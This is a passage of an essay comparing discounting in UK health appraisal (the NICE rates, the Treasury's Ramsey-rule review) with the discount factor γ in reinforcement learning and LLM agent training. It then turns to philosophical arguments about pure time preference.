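Milton Weinstein and William Stason made the classic case for discounting costs and health at a single rate in 1977, on grounds of consistency. Suppose a programme costs £10,000 today and gives somebody one QALY in 40 years. Invested at 3.5%, the £10,000 would grow to about £39,600 by then, so the programme is equivalent to spending £39,600 in year 40 for a QALY that year. If a QALY is worth the same amount of money at any date, that is no better than spending £39,600 today for a QALY today. Discounting the distant QALY at 3.5% gives the same figure, £39,600 per QALY. Leaving it undiscounted gives £10,000, which makes the programme look four times better only because the spending and the QALY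 are counted at different dates.

Hayden Holmes, another participant in the York Health Economics Consortium discussion, objects that people cannot save health as they can money, and that they may prefer to have a little less health now and more later. Both points are fair, but the consistency argument requires only that money keep its value over time, not that people can save health, and a government that spends less today can borrow less.

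In 1983, Emmett Keeler and Shan Cretin described a paradox that arises when health is discounted at a lower rate than costs. With costs discounted at 3.5% a year and health at 1.5%, postponing a whole programme by a year reduces its discounted cost by more than its discounted benefit, so its cost per QALY falls by about 2%. A programme that costs £30,000 per QALY if it starts today would cost £24,700 if it started in ten years and £20,300 if it started in twenty. The same reasoning applies again each year, so a health service that always chose the lowest cost per QALY would keep postponing the programme and never treat anyone.

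One reply is that no NICE committee faces this choice. Committees decide whether to fund a drug for the people who need it now, and most of those people cannot wait ten years while the money earns interest. This answers the practical worry, but the arithmetic is still inconsistent.

A better argument for the lower rate is that people will pay more for a year of health as they grow richer, so a QALY in 40 years should be worth more pounds than a QALY today. If its value rises by 2% a year and the rate on money is 3.5%, a later QALY loses only about 1.5% of its present value for each year of delay. The Dutch rules follow this reasoning and discount health at 1.5% and costs at a higher rate. This argument accepts Weinstein and Stason's logic but rejects their premise that a QALY is worth the same amount of money at every date.

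The rising value of a QALY also weakens the paradox if programmes are judged by their net benefit in pounds rather than their cost-effectiveness ratio. Say a QALY is worth £30,000 now, its value rises by 2% a year, and the programme's costs stay the same. Waiting a year then increases the net benefit only if the programme costs more than about £12,900 per QALY. Cheaper programmes should start at once, and more expensive ones should still wait, but not for ever. One that only just breaks even today should start in about 43 years.

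It is hard to settle whether the value of health does rise, and NICE's own record is some evidence against it. NICE's threshold stayed at £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY from 2004 until 2026, while general prices rose by well over half, so the amount the NHS offered for a QALY fell in real terms. By that measure the value of health was falling, and the Dutch argument would support discounting health at a higher rate than costs. Supporters of that argument can answer that the threshold stayed the same because of inertia and doesn't reflect what the public thinks health is worth. The disagreement is about whether a QALY's value is what people would pay for it or what the NHS has to give up elsewhere to provide it.

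### How the Treasury arrived at 3.5%

The three parts of the Treasury's 3.5%, for time preference, growing wealth and risk, come from the Ramsey rule, a formula from the economics of saving:

r = δ + μg + L

Freeman and Groom, whose review of the rate appeared on 30 June 2026, kept the framework but changed several of the numbers.

| Term | Meaning | Treasury's old value | Proposed value |
|---|---|---|---|
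| δ | Pure time preference | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| μ | How quickly an extra pound loses value as people get richer | 1 | 1.25 |
| g | Yearly growth in consumption per person | 2% | 1.5% |
| R | Allowance for rare economic disasters | None | −0.5% |
| L | Risk | 1% | 1% |
| r | Discount rate | 3.5% | 3% |

Without L, the new values add up to 1.875%. Freeman and Groom rounded this up to 2% after comparing it with government bond yields, a survey and other countries' rules, and then added the 1% for risk. The old growth figure was the average for 1949 to 1999, which they judged too high for the present.

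The wealth term, μg, made up more than half of the old rate and reflects a judgement about how to weigh gains to richer and poorer people. With μ at 1, an extra pound is worth half as much to somebody who has twice as much to spend, whether that person lives now or in 2060. Freeman and Groom want the Treasury to use the same figure, 1.25, both among people alive today and between the present and the future. At that value, a pound counts 2.4 times as much when it goes to someone with half the income.

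A higher income does not make a year of life worth less to the person who lives it, so the Treasury dropped μg, the term for rising incomes, from its discount rate for health. The other two terms, 0.5% and 1%, add up to its 1.5% rate. NICE uses 3.5% for QALYs, so it in effect discounts a child's later years partly because the country will be richer by then.

The old risk term, L, was also flawed because it combined the risks of catastrophe, individual deaths and project obsolescence without giving the share of each. In a drug appraisal this can count the same death twice, because the model already includes each patient's yearly chance of dying. Freeman and Groom recommend keeping individual mortality out of the discount rate. They justify the 1% instead by arguing that most public projects bring the largest benefits when the economy is doing well, which is when people need them least.

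### What the review proposed for health

Freeman and Groom propose abolishing the separate discount rate for health. Departments would instead assign health a money value in each future year, let that value rise over time, and discount the result at 3% like everything else. Freeman and Groom accept that the 1.5% rate was "not strictly incorrect" but think a single rate would make departments more consistent. They point out that, with the old numbers, increasing the value of health by 2% a year and discounting it at 3.5% gives nearly the same result as discounting health at 1.5%.

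At a rate of 3%, the outcome depends on which growth figure departments choose. The possible outcomes differ widely for the cancer that a vaccine averts after 38 years.

| Yearly rise in the value of health | Effective rate on health | Weight kept after 38 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | 33% |
| 0.75% | 2.2% | 43% |
| 1.5% | 1.5% | 57% |
| 2% | 1.0% | 69% |

A department that had been using 1.5% would give this woman more weight than before if it assumed growth of 2%, and much less if it adopted the 3% rate but ignored growth. Freeman and Groom regard about 2% as an acceptable default for now and call for research into how much more people pay for health as their incomes rise. Most of the argument over how much weight to give future patients would therefore shift from the discount rate to that estimate, where fewer people are likely to notice it.

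They make an exception for projects that pay off mainly in a national disaster, such as preparations for a pandemic, which would get a rate of 1.5%. HPV vaccination would presumably not qualify, since the cancers it prevents would occur with or without a disaster. If vaccines saved two people's lives 30 years from now, one from a pandemic and the other from cancer, the first person would count for about 1.5 times as much as the second, before accounting for any growth in the value of health.

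The review also recommends that analysts stop testing how results change with the discount rate, on the grounds that a present value should be a single number, the Treasury's best view of what a project is worth. For projects that span generations, analysts would instead publish the undiscounted net benefits year by year, so that people could debate fairness separately. Beyond 125 years, a fuller analysis of welfare would replace the standard rates.

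A year-by-year profile shows more clearly than any present value who has to wait for health benefits. For the vaccine and the cure, it would show one woman gaining 25 QALYs over the next 25 years and the other gaining 25 QALYs starting in year 39. But it would not show whether the decision depends on the discount rate, which was what mattered for mifamurtide. Publishing both pieces of information would take very little work. A drug for today's children might not count as a project that spans generations either, in which case its appraisal would include neither piece of information.

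### What the Treasury and NICE have done

Within months, on 4 September, the Treasury announced that it would lower the rate, according to Reuters' *Britain eases infrastructure approval rules to boost investment* (2026). On 28 October, it changed the approach to discounting in the Green Book, its manual for judging public spending. The University of York (2026), where Freeman works, reports that the headline rate is now 3%, that ministers accepted 15 of the 23 recommendations in full and five in part, and that the Treasury will review the rate every five years. The cut to the headline rate does not by itself determine the separate rate for health.

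NICE does not have to follow the Treasury, as its higher rate for health shows, but it has considered a change before. The health department told Parliament that the consultation in NICE's last big review of methods had found an evidence-based case for 1.5%, according to an answer on the website Parallel Parliament. NICE kept its existing approach when the review ended in 2022, according to another answer on the site. In November 2026, after the Treasury's cut, the York consultants were still discussing how the cut might affect NICE. Holmes thought it unclear what principle NICE's rate rests on, so it is hard to say whether the Treasury's reasons for a cut apply.

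The government planned to raise NICE's threshold from £20,000–£30,000 to £25,000–£35,000 per QALY, as NICE explains, and the new range is now in use. DIA Global Forum's *NICE Methods Changes* notes that the unchanged discount rate limits how much the increase helps treatments whose value comes late. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Changes to NICE regulations* records that several respondents to the consultation on the new rules wanted ministers to have the power to set NICE's discount rate as well as its threshold.

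The higher threshold and a lower discount rate would help different people. The table shows how much more the NHS could pay for a one-off treatment for the child who gains 60 years and for the older adult who gains 10.

| Change | Child | Older adult |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold from £30,000 to £35,000 | +17% | +17% |
| Discount rate from 3.5% to 3% | +11% | +3% |
| Discount rate from 3.5% to 1.5% | +58% | +11% |

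The drug companies' trade body estimates that the new threshold could benefit 15,000 patients a year (Marshall, 2026, *15,000 patients per year could benefit from higher NICE thresholds, manufacturers say*). The estimate leaves out the NHS users who would lose out. Charlton found that earlier changes to NICE's approach had shifted the balance towards patients who benefit directly from its recommendations, at the expense of other NHS users. A higher threshold does the same unless the NHS gets extra money to pay for it.

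A lower discount rate would raise the same difficulty. O'Mahony, a health economist who commented on NICE's review, supports 1.5% but warns that the threshold may have to fall with it. The services that the NHS cuts to pay for new drugs also produce health in later years. At a lower rate that future health counts for more, so each pound taken from existing care loses more discounted QALYs. If NICE moved to 1.5% and brought the upper threshold back from £35,000 to £30,000, the NHS could pay 35% more for the child's treatment but 5% less for the older adult's.

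## The discount factor in reinforcement learning

NICE publishes its discount rate and has had to defend it. In reinforcement learning, the discount factor γ is usually just listed among the training settings, and researchers often copy it from earlier work. Lefebvre and Durand (2024), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, mention that early users of simulated environments tended to use the large values common in research on Atari games. But γ discounts the future by the same arithmetic as NICE's rate, so it can favour the same people.

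The discount factor γ can be a technical setting or part of the objective designers give a system. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes two discount factors that usually share one symbol. The evaluation factor is part of the problem and determines how good a policy is. The planning factor is a number the designer gives to the algorithm that searches for a policy. A designer who thinks outcomes 100 steps away matter almost as much as immediate ones may still plan with a much lower γ, because the search then works better. Someone who finds a single γ in a list of settings often can't tell which of the two it is.

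### Why a lower γ makes computation easier

Besides keeping an endless sum of rewards finite, discounting guarantees that a standard method for finding the best policy settles on an answer. The method starts with a guess at the value of each state, meaning the best return available from there, and improves the guesses with the Bellman update:

New value of a state = γ × (next reward + old value of the next state), for the best action

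Suppose that two guesses at the next state's value are V and W. After one update they differ by:

γ(reward + V) − γ(reward + W) = γ(V − W)

When we update two sets of guesses, the reward cancels and the gap between them shrinks by the factor γ. If several next states are possible, the update averages over them, and neither the averaging nor the choice of the best action can widen the largest gap. After k updates, the largest gap is therefore at most γᵏ times its original size. One of the two sets could be the true values, which the update leaves unchanged, so any starting guesses converge to the true values. Mathematicians call an update that shrinks gaps in this way a contraction.

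With γ at 0.9, 44 updates are enough to cut the error to 1% of its original size. With γ at 0.99 it can take 459, and with γ at 1 the argument does not guarantee any reduction. Rawat points out that these rates apply to dynamic programming, which uses a complete description of the environment. Reinforcement learning learns from sampled experience, and its guaranteed rates are slower.

### Why a lower γ can help when data are scarce

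Jiang and colleagues show that a short planning horizon can produce a better policy even when computing time is unlimited. They generated 1,000 random decision problems, each with ten states and two actions. For each problem they drew data sets of 5 to 50 short runs, estimated the problem's rules from each set, and computed the best policy under those rules for planning discount factors from 0 to 0.99. They then scored every policy on the true problem, using a discount factor of 0.99. The planning factor with the best score averaged between 0.4 and 0.65, and it rose as the data grew.

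The explanation is overfitting. When γ is 0, the only policy that can be optimal is the one that takes the largest immediate reward in every state. As γ rises, more policies become optimal for some possible version of the environment, until nearly all of them are. A planner with little data and a high γ therefore chooses from a huge number of policies and tends to pick one that fits the errors in its data.

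The formula for the worst-case loss has two parts. The first falls as the planning factor approaches the evaluation factor. The second, which comes from estimation error, grows with the square of the effective horizon and shrinks with the square root of the amount of data, so doubling the horizon takes at least 16 times as much data to keep this part from growing.

Later work supports the basic result. Amit, Meir and Ciosek prove in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) that, for several learning methods, lowering γ is equivalent to adding a penalty of the kind statisticians use to reduce overfitting. Lefebvre and Durand find that a short horizon may be especially helpful when the agent can observe only part of its situation, as is usual outside games.

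This is only partly reassuring for the people affected. These experiments score a policy by its total return, which can rise even when someone whose benefits come late loses all of them. The argument also justifies a low γ only while data are scarce. If a designer keeps the same γ after the data have grown tenfold, a statistical precaution becomes a lasting preference for early benefits. Britain's liver score similarly kept its five-year cap after longer records became available.

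### Discounting as a chance of ending

γ can also serve as a forecast. If the process has a chance of 1−γ of ending before every step, it reaches step k with probability γᵏ, so the expected sum of its undiscounted rewards is exactly the discounted return.

This justifies discounting only under fairly strict conditions. The chance of ending has to be the same at every step, which isn't true of a machine that wears out or a contract that expires on a known date. The process also has to end for everyone at once. If one patient may leave a clinic's care, that patient's later benefits deserve less weight, but γ reduces the weight of every patient's later benefits. And if the training simulation already includes the event that might end the process, discounting by γ counts it twice. Freeman and Groom wanted to keep the risk of death out of the discount rate in drug appraisals for the same reason.

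### Two loops and two people

The choice between A and B at the start was made once, but reinforcement learning often involves repeated choices, and repetition makes the effect of γ more drastic.

Suppose that a system sends out a delivery van, over and over. Every round takes ten steps and ends back at the depot. On the early loop, the van delivers 2 units of benefit at step 1 of the round. On the late loop, it delivers 3 units at step 10. The system faces the same choice at the start of each round, so its best policy is to repeat one loop for ever. The returns are:

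Early loop = 2γ ÷ (1 − γ¹⁰)

Late loop = 3γ¹⁰ ÷ (1 − γ¹⁰)

They are equal when γ⁹ = 2/3, which gives γ ≈ 0.956.

| γ | Early loop | Late loop | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 2.8 | 1.6 | Early |
| 0.95 | 4.7 | 4.5 | Early |
| 0.97 | 7.4 | 8.4 | Late |
| 0.99 | 20.7 | 28.4 | Late |

Suppose the early deliveries go to A and the late ones to B. With γ at 0.95, A gets 2 units every round and B gets nothing. After 100 rounds A has 200 units, while the other policy would have given B 300. Waiting doesn't help B, because B's delivery is again ten steps away at the start of each round. With γ at 0.97, B gets 3 units every round and A gets nothing. Serving both is optimal only at the exact value of γ where the two options tie.

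### Average reward and Blackwell optimality

One alternative is to drop γ and maximize the average reward per step. The early loop averages 0.2 units per step and the late loop 0.3, so the van always goes to B. *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (Naik, Shariff and colleagues, 2019) recommends this objective for continuing tasks, which have no natural end, such as managing a warehouse's stock.

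One argument against discounting starts from the definition of an optimal policy, which is a policy where no other policy has a higher discounted return from any state. A table with an entry for every state can always represent such a policy. But most real problems have too many states for a table, so designers use a neural network that can represent only some of the possible policies. Among these, one policy may do better from some states and another from others, and the definition gives no way to decide which is better overall.

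The obvious repair is to average a policy's discounted return over all the states it visits, weighted by the time it spends in each. The result is the average reward multiplied by a constant, so γ no longer affects which policy ranks higher. In the van example, with γ at 0.95, the early loop has the higher return counted from the depot, 4.7 to 4.5, but the late loop has the higher return averaged over all ten positions in the round, 5.7 to 3.8. The van is at the depot for only one step in ten, but that is where the system makes its choice, so discounting favours whoever benefits soon after a decision.

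Common algorithms choose actions by their discounted return from the current state. Naik and colleagues write that, for these algorithms, the discount factor "actually changes the problem being solved".

Setting γ high enough can avoid the problem. In any decision problem with finitely many states and actions, some policy is optimal for every γ from a critical value up to 1. Such a policy, called Blackwell optimal, also maximizes the average reward. For the van it is the late loop, with a critical value of 0.956. But designers seldom know the critical value in advance, since it depends on how long actions take to have consequences. Naik and colleagues add that most algorithms become less stable as γ approaches 1.

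Blackwell optimality can also separate policies that have the same average reward. If both loops delivered 3 units, their averages would tie, but the early loop would be Blackwell optimal because it would be ahead at every γ below 1. In the earlier one-off choice between A and B, which also tied on average reward, Blackwell optimality favours B, whose option is better at every γ above 0.905.

Temporary losses do not affect average reward, so it is a poor objective for decisions whose main losses occur during the transition. An agent maximising it would accept 1,000 steps of disruption to reach a slightly better routine, however much people lost during those steps.

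Researchers still disagree about discounting. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, object to discounting where the problem doesn't inherently call for it. They argue that average-reward methods can be extended to a family of undiscounted criteria. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) also argues against discounting in continuing tasks, but acknowledges that researchers still use it widely.

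### A discount factor that depends on the situation

In *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, Pitis (2019) keeps discounting but drops the single γ. Pitis starts from seven axioms about rational preferences and derives what kind of discounting they allow.

Four of the axioms are the standard ones of expected utility theory. They imply that numbers called utilities can represent an agent's preferences, and that only the zero point and the scale of these numbers are arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. Another axiom, dynamic consistency, requires that an agent that prefers one plan to another before it acts still prefers it just after. Utilities before and after the action must then rank the remaining plans in the same order, so they can differ only in zero point and scale:

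Utility before the action = reward + Γ × expected utility after it

The reward shifts the zero point and Γ changes the scale. The axioms allow Γ to vary with the state and action, and even to exceed 1 for some of them, as long as the weight on the distant future eventually shrinks toward zero.

No fixed γ can represent the preferences in the following example. A walker moves along a cliff on one of three paths and can jump down one level at a time but can't climb up. Following the low path forever has a utility of 100, the high path 50 and the middle path 0. From the middle path, jumping down at once is worth 80 and jumping a step later is worth 70. From the high path, going down at once is worth 70 and starting a step later is worth 60.

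These numbers look reasonable, but a fixed γ cannot reproduce them. It would require a reward of 70 − 80γ for a step along the middle path and 60 − 70γ for a step along the high path. The middle path's reward is larger by 10 − 10γ, so staying on it for ever would be better than staying on the high path for ever. This contradicts the original utilities, which were 0 for staying on the middle path and 50 for staying on the high path. With γ at 0.9, they would be −20 and −30.

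A variable factor would also change the result for the van. If a designer sets Γ to 1 within each round and discounts only between rounds, the comparison is 3 units against 2, and B wins at any γ. This rule and the fixed γ are both forms of discounting, and either could pass for a technical choice.

One of Pitis's theorems shows that, for any fixed γ below 1, a designer can choose the rewards so that the best policy under that γ is also the best by the true utilities. With γ at 0.9, for example, the designer could credit the late loop's 3 units when the van leaves the depot instead of on delivery, and the system would choose that loop. This seems to support the view that γ is only a tuning constant, but in general the designer must already know the true utilities to calculate such rewards. The theorem also covers only the best policy. Inferior policies can still be ranked in the wrong order,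 like the walker's high and middle paths, and training often ends with an inferior policy.

In this framework, the agent's designer supplies the preferences, and combining the time preferences of several people is a further problem. Pitis treats discounting as part of what the designer wants, and a single fixed γ as a restriction on what the designer can express.

### The length of a step

Designers can also shorten the horizon without changing γ, by making the steps shorter. If a system with γ at 0.99 makes one decision a day, its effective horizon is 100 days. If engineers then have it decide every hour and keep γ the same, the horizon shrinks to 100 hours, or about four days. To keep the horizon at 100 days, they would have to raise γ to 0.99^(1/24), or about 0.9996.

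The same thing can happen to the van if the system starts to make decisions twice as often. A round then lasts as long as before but has 20 steps. The early delivery now comes at step 2 and the late one at step 20, and the switching point rises from 0.956 to 0.978. With γ at 0.97, the van now goes to A instead of B, although nobody has changed the payoffs or γ.

Small changes in γ also have large effects when γ is near 1. Pitis calculates that raising γ from 0.990 to 0.991 increases the value of a constant stream of rewards by more than 10%. Rounding γ to two decimal places could therefore matter as much as some policy changes that health economists debate for years.

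### OpenAI Five

OpenAI Five, the system that beat the Dota 2 world champions in April 2019, is a well-documented case of designers lengthening the horizon during training. In Dota 2, two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base. A game lasts about 45 minutes, or 20,000 of the system's steps.

In a June announcement, OpenAI (2018) described a training run for an early version of its Dota 2 system, in which γ rose from 0.998 to 0.9997. It gave the half-lives as 46 seconds and five minutes, which are correct for steps of 0.133 seconds. The run that produced the champion began a few days after the announcement, and *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports that in that run the effective horizon rose from 60 seconds to 840. *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (2019) gives the final γ as 1 − 1/6300, which matches the 840 seconds.

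| Training run | γ | Effective horizon | Half-life | Weight of an outcome 45 minutes away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early run, start | 0.998 | 67 seconds | 46 seconds | Practically none |
| Early run, end | 0.9997 | 7.4 minutes | 5.1 minutes | 0.2% |
| Champion, start | 0.9978 | 60 seconds | 42 seconds | Practically none |
| Champion, end | 0.99984 | 14 minutes | 9.7 minutes | 4% |

The designers judged each horizon by whether it helped the system win, not by whether it forecast when the game would end. A constant chance of ending that matched a γ of 0.998 would produce games of about a minute. In one experiment, they continued training an agent that had been trained with a 3-minute horizon, using several different horizons. Longer horizons raised its win rate, up to the longest they tried (6 to 12 minutes), although the gains became smaller. A second full training run, Rerun, stopped at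 a horizon of 6 minutes, and its agent still won more than 98% of its games against the champion version. The last extension, from 6 minutes to 14, was therefore not needed to reach that level.

Here γ was a tuning constant, because the win rate provided an independent test of it. A warehouse or recommendation system may have no such test. If the designers judge the system by the same discounted return used to train it, they have no way to notice that γ is too low, and in practice γ determines how much weight later outcomes get.

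Even at the end of training, a win 45 minutes away had only 4% of its full weight. The system could learn with such a short horizon partly because it received rewards along the way, for example for collecting resources. In OpenAI's simpler one-against-one version of the game, training with a reward only for winning or losing was about ten times slower. An early reward for resources stands in for a much later win, so γ alone understates how far ahead an objective reaches. This substitution works only if what is rewarded early leads to the later benefit. Collecting gold usually helps a team win, but a designer who rewards clicks or quick replies can't assume a similar link.

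OpenAI Five also had a separate setting, "team spirit", for whose rewards counted. It ran from 0, where each hero's training used only that hero's own rewards, to 1, where it used the team's average. The designers raised it from 0.3 to 1.0 during the champion's training. Lengthening the horizon alone would give a hero a reason to leave gold for a teammate only if doing so later raised the hero's own rewards. The other team's rewards counted negatively throughout, and changing γ would not have altered that.

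### Time limits that belong to the task, and time limits that don't

In many training runs, the agent also has a fixed time limit. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes limits that are part of the task from limits that designers use only to restart the agent often and give it varied experience.

When a time limit is part of the task, the agent needs to know how much time remains. "Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning" (Pardo et al., 2018) tests this with the Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns rewards for moving forward. When it had 300 steps and could observe the time remaining, it learned to leap forward just before the deadline and land in a fall. This is sensible only if the robot has nothing to do after the deadline.

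In a smaller example, an agent can wait, which earns nothing, or jump, which earns 1 point but leads into a trap that loses 1 point on every later step. With a fixed deadline, the best plan is to wait and jump at the last moment, so that the losses come too late to be counted. With no deadline and γ above 0.5, the agent should never jump. If A received the point and B bore the losses, the deadline would let A gain at B's expense, and the objective would include A's gain of 1 but none of B's losses.

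When the limit exists only for training, the later rewards are real and the designer has merely stopped watching. Pardo and colleagues recommend adding a terminal value, which they take from the agent's own estimates:

Return = discounted rewards up to step T + γᵀ × estimated value of the state at T

With this correction, the Hopper trained in episodes of only 200 steps and learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours. Without it, training assumes that no reward can follow the cut-off, an error that Pardo and colleagues call common. In another test, an agent on a small grid could reach a goal worth 50 or one worth 20, losing 1 per move, and each episode ended after three steps. The corrected agent learned to head for the goal worth 50 from anywhere on the grid, while the uncorrected one went for the closest goal.

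The correction depends on how accurate the estimate is. The agent can learn a state's value only if other episodes start near that state or pass through it, so Pardo and colleagues suggest varying the starting points. If a harm appears 1,000 steps after an action and no episode covers the steps in between, the terminal value will also omit that harm.

### Language-model agents

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, finds that nearly all frameworks for training language models now set γ to 1, which means they don't discount. They can do so because every answer ends. The model often gets a single reward at the end, such as for a correct result. If each token (a word or part of a word) counts as a step, a γ of 0.999 would reduce the reward for a correct answer to 82% of its full value at 200 tokens and 14% at 2,000 tokens.

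Agents that work through a task over many turns are usually trained the same way. *EPO* (2025) trains them on simulated household and science tasks with γ = 1 and a reward of 1 or 0 on completion. *ProCAP* (2026) likewise starts from a set-up with a single reward at the end of the episode.

Some researchers still discount by turn, which can lower task scores. *ProCredit* (2026) compares a γ of 0.95 with a γ of 1 at three model sizes. Removing the discount raised task scores by about 3 points for the smallest model, 10 for the middle one and 13 for the largest. With γ at 0.95, the first turn of a successful ten-turn attempt gets 63% of the final reward as credit, and the first turn of a 40-turn attempt gets 14%. Among successful attempts at the same task, the shortest almost always gets the most credit, an effect *ProCredit* calls a "length tax". The model therefore learns to use fewer turns.

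Discounting does no harm where extra turns are wasted. *GEM* (2025) trained a model to guess a number between 1 and 50, with a hint after each guess that the number was higher or lower. A lower discount factor, γ, pushed the model towards the most efficient strategy, halving the range each time, which takes between five and six guesses. *Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization* (2025) also discounts by turn, and finds that choosing the right γ is crucial to the result. Discounting favours users who want a quick result and companies that pay for the computing. Users whose tasks need the extra turns are the most likely to lose, though the score differences in *ProCredit* don't show which tasks failed.

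Even when γ is 1 and every turn in the episode counts in full, an agent's horizon is limited, because nothing that happens after the final score counts. *GEM* reports that developers who use GRPO, a popular method that compares several attempts at the same task, make agents efficient by adjusting the maximum number of turns instead of γ. That limit and the time of grading then determine the horizon.

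When the work has consequences after the episode, this is the uncorrected cut-off that Pardo and colleagues warn about. The reward fully represents a user who is satisfied when the task ends, but it represents someone who has to deal with the result a month later only if the grader's score accounts for those later effects. Raising γ can't help that person because γ is already at its maximum. Whether an agent trained this way disregards later consequences in use is a separate, empirical question.

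## One discount rate for many people

If discount factors and cut-offs favour some people because of when their gains fall, one might look for a neutral horizon that favours nobody. The simplest option is to count gains equally whatever their date. Some economists and philosophers reject this on moral grounds, and several theorems about endless futures seem to rule it out.

Another candidate is the market interest rate. *Choosing the Future* (Millner and Heal, 2021) describes market prices and ethics as the two dominant bases for choosing a public discount rate. Interest rates come from trades among living people who have money to lend or reasons to borrow. Children and the unborn don't take part, so using the market rate for them still needs a moral argument, even though the rate looks neutral because no official picks it.

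### The case against pure time preference

The argument for a zero rate assumes that the date of a benefit doesn't change how much it is worth to its recipient, or how much that person needs or deserves it. Once an objective has accounted separately for risk and growing wealth, any further discounting would count people for less only because their benefits come later, which on this view is unjustified. Ramsey (1928), in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and attributed it to a weak imagination.

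Tyler Cowen and Derek Parfit made the same point in 1992 with the example of someone who learns at 21 that they will soon die of cancer because Cleopatra once wanted more dessert. At the Treasury's 0.5% rate of pure time preference, a death 2,000 years away counts for about 1/21,000 of a death today. An adviser to Cleopatra using that rate would have accepted 20,000 such deaths to prevent one death in her own time.

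Ramsey was more relaxed about discounting in an earlier talk to a Cambridge discussion society, where he gave the distant end of the world almost no present value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2023) cite the economist Ken-Ichi Akao's explanation that the talk expressed a personal discount rate and the paper concerned a public one. People may neglect their own later years if they like, but an official or a designer needs a better reason to neglect other people's.

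### Special ties to people near in time

The most developed defence of pure time preference accepts that all people have equal moral status. Mogensen, in *‘The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿’?*, points out that we may care more about a spouse than about a stranger without thinking the stranger matters less in general. The next generation are our children and the one after that our grandchildren, so the special concern we owe each generation may fade as the relationship becomes more distant.

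Parfit had two objections to using this idea to justify an ordinary discount rate. One was that special ties make no difference when deciding whether to inflict grave harm. Mogensen replies that they plainly do, since most people would think it worse to turn a runaway trolley onto their own child than onto a stranger.

Parfit's other objection was that the extra concern for descendants can fall to zero but not below it, so a descendant should never count for less than a stranger alive today. Suppose a child counts three times as much as a stranger, and the extra weight halves with each generation. The weights are then 3, 2, 1.5, 1.25, approaching 1, whereas a constant discount rate would take them towards zero. Mogensen accepts that the rate must fall over time. A falling rate can lead later generations to reject earlier plans, but Mogensen sees nothing irrational in this, because they are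 different people with different loyalties.

The rule that a descendant never ranks below a stranger sharply limits how much discounting this argument can support. A constant 1.5% a year, which the economist William Nordhaus used for pure time preference in climate models, reduces the weight of someone living 500 years from now to 1/1,710. Mogensen notes that this rate would be justified only if we also valued a gain to one of our own above the same gain to each of 1,710 living strangers.

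Kinship also gives a person no reason to discount strangers for living later. A rich country choosing between helping poor countries now and protecting them from climate change later is mostly choosing between strangers. Mogensen answers this by treating humanity today as the decision maker, because the next generation as a whole are its children. By analogy, two mothers who can together save two of three drowning people have a joint reason to save their own two children, although neither has a special tie to the other's child.

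Even if that argument works, it doesn't help justify the horizons in the earlier cases. The 12-year-old girl who might be vaccinated, the 50-year-old woman who might be cured and the patients on the liver list are all alive now. A tie that weakens between generations is no reason to discount the later years of someone who already exists.

### How much sacrifice a zero rate demands

Ramsey's own results are awkward for the zero rate. For a nation that counts all dates equally, Ramsey derived this rule for saving:

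Amount saved × value of an extra pound spent = greatest possible enjoyment − present enjoyment

In Ramsey's illustration, a family has £500 a year and the greatest possible enjoyment is 8 units. If it spends £200, it enjoys 3 units, and spending an extra pound would add about 1/60 of a unit. It should therefore save the other £300, because the amount saved times the enjoyment from an extra pound (300 × 1/60) equals the 5 units by which its enjoyment falls short of the maximum. Ramsey admitted that this was far more than anyone would normally suggest.

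The demand to save can become limitless. If an extra pound is worth the same to everybody and savings earn interest, any generation that spends its wealth could have produced more enjoyment by passing it on. Each generation should then live as poorly as it can, so no generation ever enjoys the savings.

This argument assumes that a generation must make any sacrifice that increases the total. Cowen and Parfit reject that assumption and reply that if some sacrifices are too much to ask, we should limit what a generation owes and still give later people's welfare its full weight. A discount rate is a poor substitute because it also applies when the sacrifice is trivial and the later harm is severe.

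Pure time preference also gives less relief than one might expect. Ramsey worked out a case in which the value of an extra pound falls at a steady rate, μ, as people get richer. (This is the μ in the Treasury's formula.) With an interest rate i and pure time preference δ, the share of investment income to save is:

Share saved = (i − δ) ÷ (μ × i)

| Interest rate 5% | δ = 0 | δ = 0.5% | δ = 1.5% |
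|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 2 | 50% | 45% | 35% |
| μ = 4 | 25% | 22.5% | 17.5% |

The Treasury's 0.5% rate reduces the sacrifice by only a tenth, while doubling μ halves it. A zero rate requires the largest sacrifice when we also assume that extra wealth does nearly as much for the rich as for the poor. That assumption is easier to give up than the zero rate.

### Constant discounting from axioms

Equal weights hold up fairly well under the moral arguments, but they run into a mathematical difficulty when the future has no last date. In *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, Koopmans (1960) found that a few simple conditions on how to rank endless streams of outcomes imply impatience.

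Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008), in *Koopmans’ constant discounting for intertemporal choice*, repaired some technical errors in the original work and stated the conditions more cleanly. Apart from some technical requirements, they are:

- Sensitivity: what happens in the first period can affect the ranking.
- Independence: trade-offs between the first two periods don't depend on what happens later.
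- Stationarity: if two streams begin with the same outcome, removing it and moving everything else one step earlier doesn't change which is better.
- Tail robustness: changes in the sufficiently remote future don't overturn a preference.

A ranking that meets all of them must follow a discounted sum:

Value = u(x₁) + γu(x₂) + γ²u(x₃) + …, with γ between 0 and 1

Here x₁ is the outcome in the first period and u measures how good it is. The conditions require only that γ be below 1. Tail robustness comes close to assuming that the far future matters little, so it is not very surprising that the theorem excludes equal weights.

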